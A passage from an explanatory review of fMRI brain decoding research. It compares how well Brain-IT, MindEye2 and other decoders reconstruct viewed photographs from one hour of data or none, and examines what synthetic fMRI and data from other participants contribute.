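Human ratings of Brain-IT's one-hour reconstructions would also help, but Beliy and colleagues report only computed scores and example pictures. Their one-hour examples all come from participant 1, so readers can't see how the reconstructions look for someone whose brain is harder to decode. Scotti and colleagues did use human raters to evaluate MindEye2. They showed online raters a photograph with two full-data reconstructions, one of that photograph and one of another, and the raters chose the right one 97.8% of the time. The raters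 also preferred MindEye2's one-hour reconstructions to those of an older decoder, Brain-Diffuser, with the same amount of data.

In the failures the preprint shows, Brain-IT gets either the content or the layout roughly right and the other wrong. For example, it might produce the right kind of animal in the wrong position, or the wrong object with the right size, colour and position. This can happen because Brain-IT predicts layout and content with two separate BIT models, and one can be accurate when the other isn't.

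Beliy and colleagues don't say how often this happens or whether it is more common after one hour than after 40. They suggest the fMRI signal may be part of the problem. Without the original photograph, a viewer may be unable to tell which parts of a reconstruction to trust.

### Later one-hour results

Other groups are still working on adapting decoders with a single session of data, mostly by improving MindEye2. Their directly comparable reconstruction scores remain well below Brain-IT's.

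MindHier replaces the diffusion model with a generator that starts from a very small picture and adds detail at increasing resolutions. Zhang and colleagues pretrained it on several people and fine-tuned it on one hour of data from a new person. Its CLIP score was 80.2% and its Inception score was 75.4%. They list these alongside MindEye2's scores for participant 1, so the fairest comparison is with Brain-IT's scores for the same person, 94.7% and 95.9%. Zhang and colleagues attribute MindHier's low scores to overfitting, because the generator is large and an hour of scans is very little data to train it on.

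A second MindHier experiment produced much higher CLIP scores after "one session", 92.2% for participant 1 and 92.7% for participant 5, but this may not be a one-hour result in the usual sense. Zhang and colleagues describe fine-tuning only the image generator on that session. They normally train the separate network that reads the scans first and then freeze it, and it may already have learned from all of the person's sessions. That could explain the much lower score in the other experiment. Brain-IT's one-hour scores for participant 1 are still better on all eight measures.

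*Duala* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a pretrained MindEye2 and changes the fine-tuning. It keeps a new person's responses to pictures of the same kind, such as two dogs, closer together than responses to pictures of different kinds, such as a dog and a giraffe. To prevent overfitting, it also adds artificial variation to the new person's responses, based on how much the earlier participants differed from each other. With one hour of data, Duala's average CLIP score is 83.5%, the same as MindTuner's, and its PixCorr is 0.230. The paper does not compare Duala with Brain-IT.

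Their table also shows that copying results from one paper to another can introduce errors. It gives one-hour MindEye2 a CLIP score of 79.8% for participant 7, while Scotti and colleagues reported 74.3%. Both papers give a four-person average of 79.2%, but only the original individual scores produce that average.

Duala improves mainly on retrieval, which means matching scans with pictures from a set instead of making a new picture. It finds the right picture for a scan 84.5% of the time and the right scan for a picture 81.1% of the time, compared with 79.0% and 57.4% for MindEye2. *StableMind* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar scores of 84.0% and 81.7%, and describes its reconstructions only as "competitive". Its method doesn't need the earlier participants' scans during adaptation, which could matter where privacy rules prevent sharing them.

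Brain-IT has no published one-hour score on these retrieval tests, so it's unclear whether Duala or StableMind would beat it. MindEye2 and its successors use a separate output for retrieval, so a good retrieval score doesn't guarantee good reconstructions. With one hour of data, MindEye2 finds the picture participant 1 saw among 300 candidates 94.0% of the time, but its reconstructions have a CLIP score of only 80.8%.

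*MindAdapter* (2026) also uses one session per person, but calibrates the decoder with a few pictures that several participants saw. Most of its results are for a test set of 740 pictures, so they aren't directly comparable with the scores above.

A table in *NEURONS++* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Brain-IT's one-hour scores among the full-data scores of other decoders. It gives Brain-IT a PixCorr of 0.331 and an Inception score of 94.4%, compared with 0.355 and 96.2% for NEURONS++, which reconstructs both pictures and videos. With 40 hours of data, Brain-IT is ahead of NEURONS++ on all four picture scores in that table.

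## What carries over from other people, and what must the new person supply?

Brain-IT's one-hour scores could come from its shared weights, from the starting values of the new voxel embeddings, from synthetic fMRI, or from some mixture of these. The usual way to find out is an ablation, in which researchers retrain a model with one part removed or changed and compare the scores. Beliy and colleagues report several, averaged over participants 1, 2, 5 and 7:

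| Version of Brain-IT | PixCorr | Inception | CLIP | EfficientNet | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (128 functional clusters, synthetic fMRI) | 0.386 | 97.3% | 96.4% | 0.564 | 0.320 |
| No synthetic fMRI | 0.365 | 96.5% | 95.2% | 0.592 | 0.340 |
| Anatomical clusters | 0.378 | 96.6% | 95.6% | 0.589 | 0.336 |
| 8 functional clusters | 0.379 | 96.6% | 95.6% | 0.588 | 0.334 |
| 32 functional clusters | 0.383 | 97.0% | 96.0% | 0.576 | 0.325 |
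| 512 functional clusters | 0.392 | 97.4% | 96.1% | 0.569 | 0.322 |

No single change costs much. Removing the synthetic fMRI does the most damage, and it moves the true photograph's average rank by CLIP features from 37th to 49th out of 1,000. (SSIM improves slightly without it, from 0.486 to 0.494.)

Anatomical clusters score almost exactly the same as 8 functional clusters. With only 8 clusters, Brain-IT compresses a person's 40,000 voxels into 8 × 512 = 4,096 numbers, the same length as MindEye2's code. Brain-IT's CLIP score is still 95.6%, compared with 93.0% for MindEye2. So the division into 128 clusters probably explains only a small part of Brain-IT's lead with full data. The voxel embeddings can presumably make up for a poor grouping, because a voxel that responds to faces can still contribute information about faces in a mixed cluster.

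Beliy and colleagues ran all of these ablations with the full data, which has 9,000 pictures per person for learning the embeddings, and their conference poster adds no one-hour ablations. With about 500 pictures, a badly grouped voxel or a lack of synthetic scans might matter far more. The best evidence on this question comes from another group.

### Hiding a concept from one participant

In *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) asked whether a decoder can reconstruct an animal from a person's scan when only the other participants saw animals during training. The usual NSD tests can't answer this, because the training and test pictures show the same kinds of things. Shirakawa and colleagues argued in 2025 that this overlap makes decoders look better than they are.

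COCO's labels sort objects into 12 broad groups, such as animals, food and vehicles. For each group, Kim and colleagues removed every picture showing something from that group from one participant's training data and left the other participants' data alone. Removing animals from participant 1's data took out 1,934 of 9,000 pictures, and removing people took out 4,636. They did this for participants 1, 2, 5 and 7 with three decoders, then tested each decoder on pictures showing something from the removed group.

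To check whether the reconstructions contained the right object, they ran an object detector on them. Object recall is the share of cases in which the detector finds the right category. If the original photograph shows a zebra, the detector must find a zebra, whereas relaxed recall accepts any animal. Both scores count only pictures in which the detector also finds the object in the original photograph, so a perfect reconstruction would score 1.

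| Decoder | Learns from other participants? | Object recall, concept seen | Concept hidden | Concept hidden, synthetic fMRI added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | No | 0.330 | 0.073 | 0.273 |
| MindEye2 | Yes, before fine-tuning | 0.443 | 0.096 | 0.288 |
| Brain-IT | Yes, by joint training | 0.495 | 0.312 | 0.386 |

Even when the concept was in the training data, Brain-IT's reconstructions contained the right kind of object only about half the time, although their CLIP score on the same pictures was 95.0%. Removing the concept from the training data reduced the share with the right kind of object by more than a third, but lowered the CLIP score by only three points, to 91.9%.

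MindEye2 kept 22% of its object recall, the same as Brain-Diffuser, which never uses anyone else's scans. Pretraining MindEye2 on seven people who had seen the concept therefore did little or nothing to preserve its recall. Brain-IT kept 63% of its object recall.

Brain-IT's shared treatment of voxels could explain this, but so could its training schedule. MindEye2 trains first on seven people and then on the eighth, who has no pictures of the concept, so it may lose what it learned about the concept earlier. Brain-IT trains on everyone together, so the other participants' animal pictures stay in the training data until the end. Kim and colleagues didn't train a Brain-IT with the concept hidden from all eight participants, so we don't know how much of the 63% came from other people's scans. Some of it may have come from shapes and colours that Brain-IT could reconstruct without having learned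 the concept.

The loss is specific to the hidden concept. On pictures without it, Brain-IT's CLIP score was 95.7% whether or not the concept had been hidden. In a separate test, the researchers trained a version of MindEye2 from scratch on participant 1. Removing the 1,934 pictures with animals from the training set reduced its object recall for animals from 0.462 to 0.015. Removing 1,934 random pictures without animals left it almost unchanged, at 0.456.

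These experiments used a different version of Brain-IT from the one that produced the one-hour scores. Kim and colleagues trained it jointly on all eight participants, rather than freezing a finished model and fitting only new voxel embeddings. They also left out its usual synthetic fMRI so that they could measure the effect of adding some.

### Why the encoder transfers concepts better

Kim and colleagues used the Universal Brain Encoder to make synthetic fMRI for the hidden concept. They pretrained it on the other participants and adapted it to the target person without that person's scans of the concept. Then they used it to predict the person's responses to the removed photographs, and added the photographs and predicted responses to the decoder's training data. Brain-IT regained 41% of the object recall it had lost, MindEye2 55% and Brain-Diffuser 78%. The encoder helped Brain-IT least,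 possibly because Brain-IT had less to regain and had already trained on the other participants' scans.

The encoder can help because it works much better than the decoder on a concept the person never saw. The researchers tested this by predicting scans for pictures of the hidden concept, then reconstructing pictures from those predictions with a version of MindEye2 that had been trained on the concept. Object recall was 87% of what it was with an encoder trained on the person's responses to the concept. The researchers note that this figure and MindEye2's 22% apply to two particular pipelines and don't prove that encoding is always easier than decoding.

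Their explanation is that both models use pretrained image networks, but the encoder uses one to process its input picture, while the decoder uses one to generate a picture from a scan. DINOv2 was trained on many pictures of giraffes and can extract features from a new one, so the encoder only has to learn how each voxel responds to such features, which it can do from other pictures. The decoder's image generator can draw a giraffe, but the decoder hasn't been trained on any of this person's responses to giraffe pictures.

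Kim and colleagues then varied what the encoder itself had learned from. They judged each version by how much its synthetic scans helped a MindEye2 trained from scratch on one person, so that no knowledge from other participants could get in another way:

| Source of the training scans for the hidden concept | Object recall |
|---|---|
| None | 0.087 |
| Encoder trained on this person only, concept hidden | 0.218 |
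| Encoder pretrained on other people, concept hidden from everyone | 0.229 |
| Encoder pretrained on other people who saw the concept | 0.279 |
| Real scans of this person seeing the concept | 0.411 |

The best encoder raised object recall by 0.192. About two thirds of that gain (0.131) did not require anyone else's scans. Pretraining on other people's scans that excluded the concept added almost nothing (0.011), and including their responses to the concept added the remaining quarter or so (0.050). So when a person has plenty of data, most of the benefit of synthetic scans comes from the pretrained image network, and a smaller part comes from other people's scans.

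The researchers tested how much the image network matters, using participant 1 and the concept of animals. An encoder with a randomly initialised image network raised object recall only from 0.015 to 0.028, while the normal encoder, which uses DINOv2, raised it to 0.270. Replacing DINOv2 with a version of CLIP gave 0.253, so the benefit isn't specific to DINOv2. Another encoder, SynBrain, reached only 0.026 despite its pretrained image network, so a pretrained network doesn't guarantee useful synthetic scans. They trained each version only once, on one person and one concept, so small differences between them mean little.

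The synthetic scans also have to be paired with the right pictures. For participant 1, averaged over all 12 concepts, correctly paired synthetic scans closed 64% of the gap in object recall. The same number of synthetic scans of other concepts closed 2%. Pairing those scans with pictures of the hidden concept closed 12%, probably because the decoder learned to produce the concept more often. Decoders trained on correctly paired synthetic scans drew the concept where it didn't belong in only 1.6% of pictures, compared with 2.0% for decoders trained on real scans.

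In the control most relevant to Brain-IT, the researchers didn't choose the synthetic pictures to match the hidden concept. They used all 9,000 of participant 2's training pictures, about a fifth of which contained animals. This closed 49% of the gap for animals, compared with 57% when they used the removed pictures. The standard Brain-IT's synthetic fMRI is based on a much larger set of photographs, which should include all the common concepts, so that version would probably lose less than the stripped-down one that Kim and colleagues tested.

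Hiding one of the twelve broad groups is a harsh test, because someone who has never seen an animal in the scanner is missing zebras, dogs and birds all at once. When the researchers instead hid a single category, such as giraffes, synthetic scans still raised object recall from 0.179 to 0.365. But it no longer made a significant difference whether the encoder's other participants had seen that category. Other people's scans of giraffes seem to add little if the new person has already seen similar animals, such as horses and zebras.

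### How many real pictures is synthetic fMRI worth?

A short scanning session may, by chance, include few or no pictures of many concepts. Kim and colleagues drew random samples of 225 pictures, which they treat as one hour of data because each picture is viewed three times. On average, 31.5 of COCO's 80 object categories appeared in five or fewer of the 225 pictures. Participant 1's full set contains 222 pictures with giraffes and 140 with broccoli, so a random fortieth of it would have about six with giraffes and four with broccoli.

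A real NSD session, with about 500 different pictures, would have roughly twice as many examples of each category. Even so, the new person supplies only a handful of examples of many everyday objects, and the rest has to come from elsewhere.

The researchers trained all three decoders on 225, 450, 900, 1,800, 3,600 and 9,000 pictures from the target person, with and without synthetic fMRI. They added three synthetic scans for each real picture, using photographs that only other participants had seen. They then expressed the benefit as a factor *ρ*, chosen so that

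score with synthetic fMRI at *x* pictures ≈ score without it at *ρx* pictures

fits as well as possible across the different amounts of data. A *ρ* of 2 means that synthetic fMRI is worth as much as doubling the number of real pictures. The median over seven scores was 1.9 for Brain-IT, 2.2 for MindEye2 and 2.4 for Brain-Diffuser. (They left out SSIM because it barely changes with the amount of data.) For Brain-IT, the individual scores ranged from 1.8 for CLIP to 2.3 for Alex(2).

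Each additional synthetic scan helps less, at least for MindEye2. One per real picture gave 63% of the improvement that four gave, and two gave 84%. If Brain-IT's adaptation uses all 120,000 synthetic pictures, it would have about 240 for each real one, far more than Kim and colleagues tested.

Other people's data matter most when the new person has little. With 225 pictures, synthetic scans from an encoder trained only on the target person improved MindEye2 about a fifth as much as scans from an encoder pretrained on other people, and with 9,000 pictures about three quarters as much. So with an hour of data, most of the improvement comes from what the pretrained encoder learned from other people. This is the clearest evidence that such knowledge can reach a decoder through synthetic scans.

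#### The gap between two one-hour results

Kim and colleagues' Brain-IT scores at 225 pictures are far below the one-hour scores that Beliy and colleagues published:

| Decoder | Data from the new person | PixCorr | Alex(2) | Inception | EfficientNet | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-IT | 225 pictures | 0.149 | 79.2% | 80.7% | 0.822 | 0.509 |
| Brain-IT | 225 pictures and synthetic fMRI | 0.174 | 81.1% | 82.3% | 0.806 | 0.495 |
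| Brain-IT | 1 hour, as published | 0.331 | 97.1% | 94.4% | 0.648 | 0.370 |
| MindEye2 | 225 pictures | 0.148 | 82.4% | 79.5% | 0.822 | 0.476 |
| MindEye2 | 225 pictures and synthetic fMRI | 0.184 | 88.3% | 84.0% | 0.778 | 0.442 |
| MindEye2 | 1 hour, as published | 0.195 | 84.2% | 81.2% | 0.810 | 0.468 |

Having fewer different pictures can't explain much of this. Under the same restriction, MindEye2's Inception score was only 1.7 points below its published one-hour result, while Brain-IT's was 12.1 points below its own, even with synthetic fMRI.

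Kim and colleagues' copy of Brain-IT is also unlikely to be faulty. With full data and no synthetic fMRI, it scored 96.8% on Inception and 95.6% on CLIP, close to the 96.5% and 95.2% in Beliy and colleagues' ablation. This independently confirms how well Brain-IT works with full data.

The most obvious difference is the training procedure. Kim and colleagues trained Brain-IT jointly, with one participant's data cut to 225 pictures, and describe no separate adaptation step. Unless Kim and colleagues gave those pictures extra weight, the pictures made up well under 1% of the real examples, so that participant's 20 million embedding numbers may have been trained too little. Beliy and colleagues' adaptation concentrates on the new person, and it may also use far more synthetic scans than the 675 that Kim and colleagues added.

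The other possibility is that the published "hour" contained more than an hour of data, as the sample counts in the preprint might suggest. Kim and colleagues weren't trying to reproduce the one-hour result, and their results don't establish which explanation is right. But they show that Brain-IT's architecture isn't enough by itself. With 225 pictures and joint training, Brain-IT loses its lead over MindEye2, and with synthetic fMRI added to both models, it falls behind on all five scores in the table.

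### Synthetic responses from an average brain

The encoder in these experiments still needs some scans from the new person. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (Benchetrit, Careil and colleagues, 2026) tested synthetic responses that aren't fitted to the person at all. TRIBE v2 is an encoder from Meta, trained on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people watching videos, listening to audio or taking in language. It predicts how an average brain would respond. The researchers turned each photograph into a three-second still video and used the predicted response as an extra training example.

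They tested this on two datasets, NSD and BOLD5000. BOLD5000 contains 3-tesla scans of four people looking at photographs. They trained a separate decoder for each person to predict the picture's features, and measured how often the right picture was among the ten best matches in the test set. With a tenth of the NSD data, or about an hour of scans, adding eight synthetic responses per real one improved the accuracy of a ridge regression decoder by up to 53%. The largest improvement in the study was 68%.

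With synthetic responses, ridge regression needed only 30% of the real scanning data on BOLD5000, and 70% on NSD, to match the score it got with all the real data. Deeper networks gained less and needed about 90% on both datasets. Too many synthetic responses could make a decoder worse, and the best ratio of synthetic to real data depended on the dataset and the decoder. These averaged responses lack each person's peculiarities, so a decoder trained on too many of them may fit the average brain instead of the person.

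Shuffling the synthetic responses among the pictures, or replacing them with random noise, gave worse results. As in Kim and colleagues' controls, adding more examples isn't enough if the responses don't match the pictures.

Benchetrit and colleagues also tested reconstruction with DynaDiff, a decoder that works on the changing fMRI signal instead of one number per voxel. Adding an equal number of synthetic responses to the full set of real NSD data raised the pixel correlation from 0.055 to 0.145 and improved seven of the eight standard scores for all four people. With twice as many synthetic responses, the average scores fell back towards the original level. The starting correlation was very low, though, so the result is weak evidence about how synthetic responses would affect a strong decoder such as Brain-IT.

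Ridge regression trained only on synthetic responses did no better than chance on NSD. The deeper network trained the same way did better than chance on both datasets, but the best results always required real scans from the person. A decoder can learn something about how pictures and responses are related from an average brain, but this can't replace measurements of what the person's own brain does at each location.

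### Which explanations have direct evidence?

Synthetic fMRI is the best-supported explanation, because two groups have removed it from Brain-IT and measured the drop in performance. But it accounts for a factor of only about two, much smaller than the factor of 40 in the headline claim. Part of that 40 comes from comparing Brain-IT with older decoders, not from adaptation. Brain-IT beats MindEye2 with full data even without synthetic fMRI, so it should need fewer than 40 hours to match MindEye2. Nobody has measured how much is left to explain, or what the much larger set of synthetic scans contributes when the shared weights are frozen.

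There is good evidence that shared weights carry over to a new person in encoders. Beliy and colleagues fitted new people to a frozen encoder with as few as 100 examples, and Kim and colleagues found that pretraining the encoder on other people matters most when data are scarce. The evidence for decoders is only suggestive. Brain-IT kept much more of a hidden concept than MindEye2 did, but no one has published a comparison between a frozen Brain-IT and one whose shared weights can change during adaptation. UMBRAE did worse when Xia and colleagues froze its shared network, so freezing doesn't always help.

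There is no direct evidence about the starting values. A fairly simple experiment would provide some by adapting Brain-IT to the same hour of scans twice, once starting from the encoder's values and once from random ones.

The new person has to supply enough responses to show what each voxel does, and the choice of pictures may matter as much as their number. Removing a random fifth of participant 1's pictures from training did almost no harm, while removing the fifth that contained animals left the decoder almost unable to decode animals. That test used thousands of pictures and a decoder trained without other people's data, but an hour of pictures chosen to cover as many kinds of objects as possible might still work better than the ordinary NSD session used so far. Brain-IT has no published results with such an hour yet.

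## Can a new person be decoded without any training on that person?

To some extent, yes, but the results are much less accurate, and skipping the training doesn't always save time in the scanner. There are three ways to handle a new person:

| Approach | Does the new person supply scans paired with known pictures? | Does training change any part of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation (Brain-IT, MindEye2) | Yes | Yes |
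| In-context decoding | Yes | No |
| Zero-shot decoding | No | No |

### Using examples without training on them

In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the input, without any change to the model's weights. For example, if a user gives a language model a few translated sentences followed by an untranslated one, the model will usually translate the last one.

*Meta-Learning an In-Context Transformer Model of Human Higher Visual Cortex* (2025) applied this idea to an encoder called BraInCoRL. It handles one voxel at a time. A transformer *T* receives *n* examples, each with a picture's features **x***ᵢ* and the voxel's response *βᵢ*, and outputs a list of weights for that voxel:

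**w** = *T*((**x**₁, *β*₁), …, (**x***ₙ*, *βₙ*)).

The predicted response to any new picture is then **w** · **x**.

Ridge regression also turns examples into weights, but it fits each voxel separately, without any earlier training. BraInCoRL first trains on simulated voxels with random weights and added noise, then on real voxels from other people, so it needs fewer examples to find plausible weights for a new voxel.

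With 100 pictures from a new person, BraInCoRL explained 13% of the variance in participant 1's responses and 15% in participant 2's, averaged over regions that prefer faces, places, bodies, words or food. Ridge regression explained 7% and 8% with the same 100 pictures, and a model fitted to all 9,000 pictures explained 18% and 19%. BraInCoRL reached about three quarters of the full-data result with about 1% of the pictures.

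### From voxel rules to the picture

BrainCoDec, the decoder in *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding*, builds on BraInCoRL and works in two stages:

1. BraInCoRL uses the new person's examples to infer the weights of each voxel in the higher visual cortex, the areas that respond to content more than to simple edges.
2. A second transformer receives each voxel's weights together with its response to an unknown picture. It combines these pairs across voxels and outputs the picture's CLIP features, a list of 512 numbers.

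Suppose a picture had only two features, *a* for how strongly it shows an animal and *b* for how strongly it looks like an indoor scene. Stage 1 finds weights of (2, 0) for one voxel and (1, 1) for another, so their predicted responses are 2*a* and *a* + *b*. In a new scan, the voxels respond with 2 and 0.5. Solving 2*a* = 2 and *a* + *b* = 0.5 gives *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.5, so the picture probably shows an animal outdoors.

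With thousands of noisy voxels, no set of features fits all the responses exactly. One could look for the features that minimise the total error,

Σ (**w***ₖ* · **x** − *βₖ*)²,

where *k* runs over the voxels. The researchers tried this, and it found the right picture less than 2% of the time on average. The weights from stage 1 contain errors of their own, and this calculation treats them as exact. The second transformer trains on imperfect weights, so it can learn to compensate for them.

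Brain-IT and BrainCoDec both start with an encoder's description of each of the new person's voxels. Brain-IT has to train on that person's scans to get the description, while BrainCoDec calculates it in a single pass. Neither method needs the new person to view pictures that other people have also seen.

### How much scan time do 200 examples take?

The researchers trained BrainCoDec on three of participants 1, 2, 5 and 7 and tested it on the fourth, using 200 of that person's pictures as examples. It ranked the right test picture first 22.7% of the time and among the top five 54.0% of the time. MindEye2, with anatomical alignment and no examples, ranked it first about 3% of the time. The size of the candidate pool is unclear because the paper follows MindEye2's retrieval protocol, which uses 300 pictures, but its illustrations draw on 907. Guessing would rank the right picture first 0.3%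 of the time with 300 candidates and 0.1% with 907.

Showing the 200 pictures takes 48 minutes, because these four participants saw each one three times, and NSD's rate was 750 viewings an hour. By the same calculation, BraInCoRL's 100 pictures take 24 minutes. Showing 200 pictures once each would take 16 minutes, but the researchers averaged each response over the repeated viewings, and without that the responses would be noisier and accuracy would probably fall. The researchers also left out unreliable voxels, which they could identify only from repeated viewings.

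In-context decoding needs nearly as much scan time from a new person as the nominal one hour that Brain-IT uses. It mainly saves computing, since nobody has to train a model for each person.

BrainCoDec's accuracy can't be compared directly with Brain-IT's, because BrainCoDec was tested on retrieval and Brain-IT has one-hour scores only for reconstruction. BrainCoDec produces no pictures, although the researchers say that an image generator could be added. The closest comparison is with MindEye2, which finds the right picture among 300 about 79% of the time after training on an hour of scans. If BrainCoDec's pool was the same size, using the scans as examples is far less accurate than training on them. Some of that gap may exist because MindEye2 uses a broader region of the brain and predicts much more detailed picture features.

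Little of the gap comes from BrainCoDec not having trained on the test person. When the researchers included that person in its training, it ranked the right picture first about 27% of the time, only four or five percentage points more than before. Giving it all 9,000 pictures as examples instead of 200 also made little difference. Adaptation, by contrast, keeps improving with data well beyond the first hour.

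The researchers also tested BrainCoDec, trained only on NSD, on three people from BOLD5000, the 3-tesla dataset. With 20 examples, it picked the right picture out of 20 candidates 31% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Each example was an average of four viewings at ten-second intervals, so the 20 examples took about 13 minutes. This is encouraging for use on other scanners, but choosing among 20 pictures is much easier than choosing among hundreds.

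### Decoding with no examples

A zero-shot decoder has no examples that show what a new person's voxels respond to, so it has to rely on what is typical for their positions in the brain. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pictorial Cortex*, projected everyone's visual areas onto a standard map of the brain's surface. They combined four datasets:

| Dataset | People | What they saw | Held out for testing |
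|---|---|---|---|
| NSD | 8 | Photographs | Participant 1 |
| BOLD5000 | 4 | Photographs | Participant 1 |
| Natural Object Dataset (NOD) | 30 | Photographs | Participant 1 |
| Human Connectome Project (HCP) | 177 | Films | Participants 1–10 |

Together these contain 816,660 scan-picture pairs from 219 people. Some BOLD5000 pictures also appear in NSD's test set, so the researchers removed them from training.

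The PictorialCortex decoder first compresses each surface map into a short code, using a network that was trained on scans of more than 40,000 people who were resting rather than looking at pictures. A second network splits the code into a part that describes the picture and a part for unrelated variation. This second network also receives a learned vector for the person and another for the dataset, to account for typical differences between people and between datasets.

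To separate the two parts, the training takes scans of two people viewing the same picture and swaps their picture parts. The network then has to rebuild both original scans. If the picture part contained one person's peculiarities, the swap would carry them into the other person's rebuilt scan and increase the error.

A new person has no learned vector, so PictorialCortex uses a neutral one. It then generates versions of the scan that each training participant in that dataset might have produced. It extracts the part of each version that relates to the picture and averages the results. A diffusion model turns the average into a picture.

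In *ZEBRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) used only NSD. They trained one network to predict which person a scan came from, and trained the decoder to make that prediction fail, which pushes the decoder to discard information that identifies the person. They tested each of participants 1, 2, 5 and 7 after training on the other seven people in NSD.

| Decoder and test people | PixCorr | Alex(2) | Inception | CLIP |
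|---|---|---|---|---|
| PictorialCortex, NSD participant 1 | 0.158 | 82.9% | 77.1% | 77.5% |
| PictorialCortex, ten HCP film viewers | 0.133 | 74.4% | 76.1% | 77.0% |
| PictorialCortex, BOLD5000 participant 1 | 0.083 | 67.3% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| PictorialCortex, NOD participant 1 | 0.044 | 61.4% | 59.4% | 61.8% |
| ZEBRA, NSD participant 1 | 0.153 | 76.1% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| ZEBRA, NSD participants 1, 2, 5 and 7 | 0.131 | 74.6% | 72.2% | 71.5% |

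These scores are all above chance, but they are low for two-way tests. A CLIP score of 77.5% means that the right photograph would rank 226th out of 1,000 on average. PictorialCortex often reproduces the rough layout but shows the wrong object, such as cows instead of zebras or a white train instead of a white aeroplane.

The NSD rows can be compared fairly directly with Brain-IT because they use the same people, nearly the same test photographs and the same metrics. With a nominal 15 minutes of data from participant 1, Brain-IT has a CLIP score of 91.3%, and its pixel correlation of 0.336 is about twice that of either zero-shot decoder. ZEBRA's average CLIP score across four people is also below the one-hour scores of both Brain-IT (93.0%) and MindEye2 (79.2%). The decoders differ in many other ways, so the lack of training data from the new person doesn't explain the whole gap. PictorialCortex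 trained on scans of single viewings. If it was also tested on single viewings, its task was harder than ZEBRA's, which used averages of three. Brain-IT can't be compared on the other datasets because it has no published scores on them.

Wang and colleagues describe ZEBRA as comparable to fully fine-tuned models on several measures. The strongest support for this is its SSIM of 0.375, which matches that of NeuroPictor, an earlier decoder by Huo's group which used 40 hours of the person's data. But SSIM is unreliable, and NeuroPictor scores almost 22 points higher on CLIP.

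Zero-shot decoders do worse on new people than on people they trained on, but Huo and colleagues show the difference only with example pictures, calling those from new people "slightly less accurate". NeuroPictor provides a rough figure. Trained on all eight NSD participants and not fine-tuned further, it had a CLIP score of 88.9%. When Wang and colleagues trained their own version without the test person, it scored 66.0%. ZEBRA and PictorialCortex were designed to reduce this drop, so their drop may be smaller.

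Decoding a new person without training on them still requires a little data from them. Placing their brain on a standard surface requires an anatomical scan. PictorialCortex also rescales responses using the mean and spread of each session, so it requires several scans from the person, but not a record of which pictures they saw.

### Can more people replace more hours?

Zero-shot decoding might improve if the training data included enough people for almost any newcomer to resemble some of them. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Generalizing Visual Brain Decoding to Unseen Subjects*, tested this with the same 177 film viewers. They took one frame per second from four films and paired it with the brain activity over the next few seconds. This gave 3,127 pairs per person, or 52 minutes of film. They set aside 100 frames for testing and ten people as newcomers, then measured how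 often the decoder picked the right frame out of the 100:

| People in training | Total training data | Correct for new people | Correct for people in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 minutes | 2% | 79% |
| 20 | 17 hours | 15% | 83% |
| 50 | 42 hours | 29% | 83% |
| 100 | 84 hours | 37% | 82% |
| 167 | 140 hours | 45% | 82% |

The same method did badly on NSD. Trained on about 200 hours of scans from six people, it picked the right photograph out of 300 only 1% of the time for the other two people. At first sight, 140 hours from 167 people are far more useful than 200 hours from six.

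But the film test is much easier than decoding a new picture. Kong and colleagues chose the test frames at random from films that everyone in the training group had watched, so the decoder had usually trained on frames from one second before and after. It could succeed just by recognising a moment in a familiar film. PictorialCortex used the same split for its film viewers, so the CLIP score of 77.0% for those viewers has the same weakness.

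The photograph results are better evidence, and they suggest a smaller benefit. ZEBRA's CLIP score for participant 1 rose from 63.7% with four training participants to 72.3% with seven. PictorialCortex trained on about 200 people and reached 77.5%, but we can't attribute all five extra points to the additional people because its design is different. But Huo and colleagues found that combining the datasets improved most scores, especially for NSD and BOLD5000, which have few participants. The improvement was steepest between 10 and 25 people and had flattened considerably by 150.

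*Many Brains, One Geometry* used a stricter test, leaving an entire dataset out of training, including all its people and pictures. Adding training datasets improved retrieval on all seven datasets tested this way, by 11% to 92% in relative terms. As in the other studies, adding people also added data, so the separate effect of more people is unknown.

In one experiment, Kong and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed and varied which people it came from. For each of two newcomers, they compared training on the 20 people whose brain responses were most similar to the newcomer's with training on the 20 whose responses were least similar. The similar group gave 21% accuracy for both newcomers, while the dissimilar group gave 8% for one and 2% for the other. Adding the dissimilar people to the similar ones barely lowered accuracy. A large training group may therefore help mainly because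 it is more likely to include people like the newcomer. Selecting those people in advance would require scans of the newcomer watching the same films, so the method would no longer be zero-shot.

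## Would one hour be enough outside this dataset, for example with patients?

An hour of data is probably enough to decode pictures well above chance for a healthy volunteer who looks at everyday photographs in a research scanner, though accuracy may be lower than Brain-IT's published scores. The closest test of this used a different decoder and only one new person. With patients, many problems other than too little data could make decoding fail.

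### What a shorter scan would make possible

If one session is enough, the scanner time NSD used for one participant would cover 40 people. Researchers could then study how visual responses vary across a population, for example with age, and include people who can manage one visit but not 40.

The hour covers only the adaptation, though. To test Brain-IT, Beliy and colleagues also needed the new person's responses to 1,000 other photographs, each shown three times, which takes four more hours. Most studies wouldn't need so many photographs. Showing fifty of them three times each would take 12 minutes at NSD's pace.

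Jeffay writes that Brain-IT could eventually help doctors assess awareness in patients who can't speak or move after a stroke or a severe brain injury. He also mentions research on imagination, dreams and hallucinations, but adds that nobody has shown that Brain-IT can reconstruct dreams or arbitrary thoughts.

In a statement quoted by the Chinese news service Cailian Press (财联社) in *AI“读心”新突破* (2026), Irani also says that reading dreams may become possible if researchers overcome all the obstacles. Irani describes video, including the moving pictures of a dream, as especially hard to decode. The lab is working on sound first and hopes to move on to video.

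The team has shown that Brain-IT can reconstruct photographs that NSD participants were looking at. Blizovsky also limits the finding to that setting and points out that the experiments were not a clinical test in a broad population.

### A newly scanned person

In *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* (July 2026), researchers at Princeton and elsewhere adapted a pretrained decoder, MindEye2 rather than Brain-IT, to someone outside NSD. That person was one of the researchers, a healthy 23-year-old man who had two sessions in a 3-tesla scanner.

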